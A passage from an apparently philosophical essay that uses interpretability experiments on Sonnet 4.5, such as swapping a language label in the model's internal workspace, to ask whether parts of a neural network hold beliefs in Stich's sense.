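However, the workspace matters for reasoning. When the researchers suppressed its most active directions across most of its layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. As with Lennon's name, steps on the page don't have to be held inside the network. A state in the workspace can therefore enter many inferences, as Stich requires of a belief, but the whole model makes those inferences.

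The best candidate for a belief held by a part of the network is a state outside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then described the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But its behaviour, like Agnes's, didn't fit its answers. When asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

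A state that the swap didn't change must have carried the information that the passage was in Spanish. It guided both the model's writing and its detection of the odd sentence, so it did more than a single reflex would. But the model couldn't use it to name the language or an author, and Stich would probably call it subdoxastic. The researchers' swap also created the conflict between the model's answers and its writing, which had agreed before.

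Information outside the workspace can sometimes enter it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the workspace. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the count did appear in the workspace. The model could also give the first letter of the number as a word, "F". A question was therefore enough to make the count available for other uses. Agnes, by contrast, expresses only her trust in Ralph when asked whether he is faithful.
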